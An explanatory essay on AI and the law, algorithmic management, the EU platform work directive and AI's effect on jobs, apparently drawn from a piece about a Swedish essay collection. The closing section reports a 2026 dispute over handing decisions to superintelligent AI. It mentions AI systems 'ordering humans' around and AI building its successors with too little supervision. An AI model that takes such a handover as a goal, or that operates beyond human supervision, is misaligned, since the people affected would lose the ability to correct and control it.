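The EU has instead changed the rules on who must compensate whom, with mixed success. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people who sue over harm caused by someone else's negligence with an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the negligence had led to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

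The new Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains in force. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Under the old directive of 1985, the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which Parliament had considered too difficult with robots that learn. Under the new one, courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

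This partly answers Magnusson Sjöberg's worry about self-driving cars. A passenger injured by a defective driving system can claim against its manufacturer without the car having to be a legal person. The directive does not help the hotel, because it compensates natural persons for injury, damage to property and loss of data, and does not cover purely financial losses. The hotel would have to rely on its contract with the maker, which may well limit the maker's liability.

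### Ruling out personhood in advance

Some American states have denied AI legal personhood before the question could reach their courts. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also excludes animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property or serving as company directors. Courts were unlikely to recognise an AI system as a person anyway, so such laws have little immediate effect. They would, however, rule out even the limited registration that Lehrberg imagines for ownerless taxis, unless the legislature changed the law.

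Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, also opposes legal personhood for any artefact. One of her reasons is that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would, if given responsibility, become a means for capital to extend its power. A company could, for example, register a thousand agents like the hotel's, each with a small fund, keep the profits of those that bargained well and let the others go bankrupt. Rules on minimum funds or compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but the more money they required, the less a company would gain from making its agents persons.

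This objection is strongest against personhood granted for commercial convenience. Lehrberg treats a sentient AI system as a separate, speculative case. He argues that the reasons for recognising such a system as a person would be moral, and that it would probably need consciousness, self-awareness and emotions. If such a system existed, the cost to its creditors would be a poor reason for treating it as property.

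## The 2023 sequel and its questions about work and control

Akenine, Stier and colleagues published a sequel, *Människor och AI: Fem år senare* ("Humans and AI: Five years later"), in 2023. It is also an essay collection and can be read without the first. The nine writers are Akenine, Stier, Magnusson Sjöberg, Nicklas Berild Lundblad, Victor Bernhardtz, Michael Björn, Nadja Friborg, Mats Koraeus and Fredrik Sandberg. Larsson is not among them. The 2018 book had about fourteen chapters, so the sequel probably has fewer essays, unless some of the nine wrote more than one.

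The publisher mentions the pandemic and the return of war to Europe, then asks what happens if a machine turns up that can predict the future correctly, whether an AI that thinks for itself is any closer, and whether people understand better how to control its development. It also asks how people will insure themselves, and whether AI will run their metaverses (the shared virtual worlds that several technology companies were then promoting), run intelligence services or take over from managers. The two essays known from 2018 concern norms and legal responsibility. The publisher's questions are more about who gets to predict, watch and direct other people, though the unknown essays of 2018 may have covered that too.

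The questions about prediction and insurance are connected, because insurance depends on nobody knowing who will suffer the loss. Suppose one house in 1,000 will burn down next year, at a cost of 2 million kronor. If nobody knows which one, each owner can pay 2,000 kronor and the insurer can cover the loss. If a machine identifies the house, the other 999 owners have no reason to pay, and its owner faces a premium of 2 million kronor unless the fire can be prevented. Better but imperfect forecasts have a milder effect of the same kind, because insurers can charge more to the people most likely to need help.

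### Letters to a minister who may not exist

Magnusson Sjöberg's essay in the sequel is "Brev till Visdomsministern om det funnits någon sådan" ("Letter to the Minister of Wisdom, had there been one"). She had already published letters to this minister in Edquist, Huvila and Lind's *Makten över information* (2022) ("Power over information"), an Uppsala University report in which researchers wrote, in a voice other than their own, to people with power over information. The sequel's version may differ from the earlier one.

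Her three letters are all dated 2050 and signed by successive versions of herself, from CecMagSjo123 to CecMagSjo789. In the first, the government has ministers for data, information and knowledge, and she thinks it also needs one for wisdom. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has collapsed after thirty years. It contained so many vague terms that the people applying it developed "normafasi", a sort of aphasia for norms, and citizens lost nearly all trust in the legislature. Later rules on AI did little better. She also describes a conflict that Swedish law already has to deal with. Protecting privacy means keeping as little data as possible, but people can only find out what happened to someone if an authority has kept the records.

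The letters return to the digital person, the new legal entity she had proposed in her earlier essay. In the second letter, it has been a breakthrough for business and legal certainty, because someone can now be held to obligations for which no one was clearly responsible before. But the first letter describes an "ejjag" (not-me) doctrine of avoiding liability whatever the consequences, and its keenest supporters include digital lawyers, who are themselves digital persons. This is satire and shouldn't be read as a change of position, but it does suggest that she saw the main danger in her own proposal, that a new legal entity might become one more party to blame.

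Lina Rahm replies on behalf of the ministry that the Minister of Wisdom is probably a bug caused by a faulty intranet connection. She also disagrees about the not-me doctrine, which she considers a starting point of computerised administration rather than a result. In her view, the rules for processing data distribute rights and duties, and so shift responsibility.

By the third letter, politicians are a protected species living in digital shelters, and new professions have appeared, such as technology interpreters, who mediate between suppliers and users. Magnusson Sjöberg ends the letter with "Svar förväntas ej" (no reply expected), though she ended the first two by asking for an answer.

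### Is your next manager an algorithm?

The publisher follows this question with another, "Vore det inte skönt?" (wouldn't that be nice?). It is unclear which of the nine writers addressed it, though one of them, Bernhardtz, had certainly thought about it. The OECD's profile *Victor Bernhartz*, which misspells his name in its title, describes him as ombudsman for digital labour markets at Unionen, Sweden's largest trade union. Unionen published his report on machines as bosses in 2019.

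In AI Innovation of Sweden's 2019 interview *Can AI replace your boss?*, Bernhardtz expected software to take over parts of recruitment and staff planning fairly soon, but thought people would still do most managerial work. He worried that managers would trust a system's recommendations without checking for bias or missing information. He mentioned failed attempts at automation that left employees with no manager to talk to, only "the system". His claim that machines would not learn complex human interaction in the foreseeable future looks weaker now that chatbots hold long personal conversations. His point about missing information is more convincing today, since a system may still have little information about why someone had a bad week.

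Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software to assign, monitor or assess people's work. *Vad händer med arbetsmiljön när AI blir chef?* ("What happens to the work environment when AI becomes the boss?"; Håkansta, 2025) describes how it works in several trades. In warehouses, a voice in a headset tells workers what to fetch, in what order and how quickly, while the system logs how long they spend on each task and on breaks. Call centre software distributes the calls and counts how many each person handles. Some of it is also said to detect whether employees sound cheerful enough. Delivery and taxi platforms go further and may adjust pay to demand or suspend a worker without human involvement.

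These functions affect one another. Suppose a platform sets a bicycle courier a target of three deliveries an hour, based on ordinary days. It snows, and the courier manages two. The software records a score of 67 per cent, and because it gives the best shifts to couriers who score above 80, this one earns less the following week. If the software had lowered the target to two because of the snow, the score would have been 100. Håkansta reports that systems that account for factors such as weather and staffing seem to put less extra pressure on workers. Letting workers depart from the instructions when they know better also seems to help.

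Estimates of how common this is vary enormously. Håkansta cites an OECD survey in which 79 per cent of the companies in four European countries used some form of algorithmic management. Lind (2026), in *När AI blir din chef* ("When AI becomes your boss"), presents EU figures that distinguish degrees of exposure:

| Exposure | Share |
|---|---|
| Mild: at most one form of monitoring and one of algorithmic management | 42% |
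| Monitoring and evaluation, common in banking and insurance | 9% |
| Monitoring and direction, common in mining, transport and warehouses | 7% |
| All forms, typical of platform work | 2% |

The two results are compatible because a company can count as a user in the OECD survey if it has just one scheduling program. The second result better indicates how many people have something like an algorithm for a boss, and they are still a small minority. According to Lind, the practice is less common in the Nordic countries and western Europe than in central and eastern Europe or the United States. He thinks this is probably because of strong unions, collective agreements and active labour market policy rather than less digitalisation.

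Lind also explains why companies might automate managers before workers. Robots are expensive and risky, while software and labour are relatively cheap, so it can be profitable to keep the workers and have a program direct them. The Swedish debate of 2017 to 2019 was mostly about robots taking jobs and less about this possibility.

Whether algorithmic management would be "nice" depends largely on how employers use it. Software can apply the rules on rest periods consistently, reduce heavy lifting and perhaps judge people less arbitrarily than a bad manager does. The research Håkansta reviews suggests that employers have so far used it more for control and a faster pace of work than for support. Lind presents a study of logistics workers that examined links between algorithmic management and outcomes such as accidents, poor sleep and psychological distress. Such links are hard to interpret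 because the most closely monitored jobs may also be the most physically demanding.

In a more encouraging case, a Swedish mining company involved employee representatives early when it introduced a system for tracking where people were underground. They agreed that the company would anonymise the data and use them only for safety, and the work environment seems to have improved.

### The platform work directive in Sweden

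The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Under these rules, the courier in the snow could find out how the score worked and challenge its consequences.

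The directive also deals with whether the courier is an employee. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that many have no sick pay or injury insurance. The EU estimates that platforms wrongly treat at least five million people as self-employed.

A Swedish government inquiry proposed a separate Platform Work Act in January 2026. According to Eurofound (2026), the act's eight chapters follow the structure of the directive so that courts will interpret the two consistently. A person who works under a platform's direction and control would count as an employee unless the platform proved otherwise. According to the Swedish government's summary, platforms would also have to provide channels through which workers can contact one another and their unions, which matters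 to couriers because they have no canteen to meet in. The privacy authority would supervise data protection, and the Work Environment Authority the rest.

Fritz (2026) argues in *Tveksamt om svenska plattformsarbetare får bättre arbetsförhållanden* ("Doubtful whether Swedish platform workers will get better working conditions") that the proposal gives platforms too many ways to avoid being treated as employers. Courts would still decide who is an employee through the overall assessment that Swedish law already uses, and the inquiry's commentary on the new rule does not mention that EU case law may weigh the same facts differently. The presumption of employment would not apply in tax, criminal or social insurance cases. The directive permits this, but a courier could then be Foodora's employee in a dispute about wages and self-employed when claiming benefits. Fritz contrasts this with a 2023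 judgment in which Ireland's Supreme Court treated Domino's pizza drivers as employees for tax purposes because the company directed and controlled them.

Sweden missed the deadline, and the government now plans to present a bill around the end of April 2027 and have the law in force in August, eight months late, according to von Scheele (2026) in *Sverige vill införa EU-direktiv om plattformar 8 månader för sent* ("Sweden wants to introduce EU platform directive 8 months late"). The new labour minister, Magnus Demervall, previously ran the business organisation Företagarna, which wants to stop the directive. Among EU countries, only Italy and Slovakia had notified the European Commission of complete legislation, von Scheele found. Simet and Bacciarelli also count Estonia, probably because they include laws that have been passed but not yet fully reported.

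Even a law passed on time would not have covered most people managed by algorithms, since warehouses and call centres are not usually platforms. TCO, the confederation of Swedish white-collar unions, points out that automated monitoring and decisions also occur outside the platform economy, and doubts that a special law for platforms is the right approach. It still wants Sweden to implement the directive quickly.

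Other employees have to rely on more general rules. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A manager who dismisses someone on an AI system's advice must be able to understand the advice and have a real chance to decide otherwise. The restriction has exceptions, for instance where a contract requires automation, and Håkansta notes that their limits are unsettled. It is also unclear whether a worse shift counts as a significant effect. Swedish employers must also negotiate with unions, and Lind considers such influence more effective than transparency alone, since a worker who understands an unreasonable target still has to meet it.

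### AI and the number of jobs

The replacement of workers remains a separate worry, and a system that does most of a task does not necessarily eliminate the job. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). That is a remarkable change in what programmers do, but the figure doesn't show how many of them Anthropic employs.

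Swedish research on IT work has a similar limitation. The EDU-AI project at Uppsala University concludes that generative AI changes how people in the industry work, learn and develop, but it does not measure employment. Researchers there are also studying "workslop", the product of careless AI use, and its effect on colleagues' engagement. If one employee saves an hour by sending out a poor report that three others each spend half an hour correcting, the workplace loses half an hour, even though the first employee looks more productive.

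### Akenine's public statements

Akenine discussed many of the same subjects in his slides on AI, quantum computers and technology-enhanced humans. The slides are undated, but he lists his seat on the government's digitalisation council, which places them between 2019 and 2023. He describes a dystopian and a utopian scenario. In the dystopian scenario, people use AI to maximise profit and productivity while ignoring new social divisions and the loss of privacy. Unsuitable data increase inequality, cheap weapons make war easier to start, and nobody can explain the systems' results or be held to account for them. In the utopian scenario, AI gives people more free time, does not discriminate and makes decisions people can understand, and everyone from developers to users has a clear responsibility.

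He also expects "advisory algorithms" to steer decisions about health, money and relationships, and says this could happen soon. An algorithm whose advice people nearly always follow is not very different from a manager. Still, he is hopeful that the right technology could make people both smarter and more human. He thinks human intelligence lies in the ability to turn experience into a rich understanding of the world, rather than in memory or statistical pattern-finding.

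In January 2023 he gave a talk at the Stockholm School of Economics called "Do we want the future we are inventing?" He asked where the limits of algorithms and automation were and whether there were moral considerations. The school's notice gives only his questions, so it is weak evidence about his views, but the questions fit the slides well and do not suggest a change of emphasis.

His employer, Microsoft, earns money when organisations adopt AI. This makes his warning about profit more notable, because it could apply to Microsoft and its customers. His wish to make everyone responsible, down to the user, is more convenient for a supplier. He may be right, but shared responsibility is easy to pass on to others, as in Magnusson Sjöberg's not-me doctrine.

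### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

The sequel's question about controlling AI development became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that once a machine has been shown to make fewer fatal mistakes than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

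Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei accused competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei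 had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Those remarks fit more easily with his reply if one accepts his distinction between governing and completing a task. He thinks letting AI govern is a "terrible idea", but has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from beginning to end. He would accept limits where automation threatens severe job disruption, or where AI builds its successors with too little supervision. Altman has also called a gradual handover a terrible idea, so the two men disagree less than one would expect from their quarrel.

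The distinction works well for a cancer drug, but less well for a manager. An employer sees drawing up next week's shifts as a task like any other, which software may do faster and more fairly, but the courier who gets the bad shifts sees a decision by someone with power over them. Amodei himself predicted in 2024 that AI systems would lead research groups and that "they'll be ordering humans" around. Staff at such a laboratory would have good reason to ask who could overrule their boss, even though the laboratory would not have handed government to a machine.
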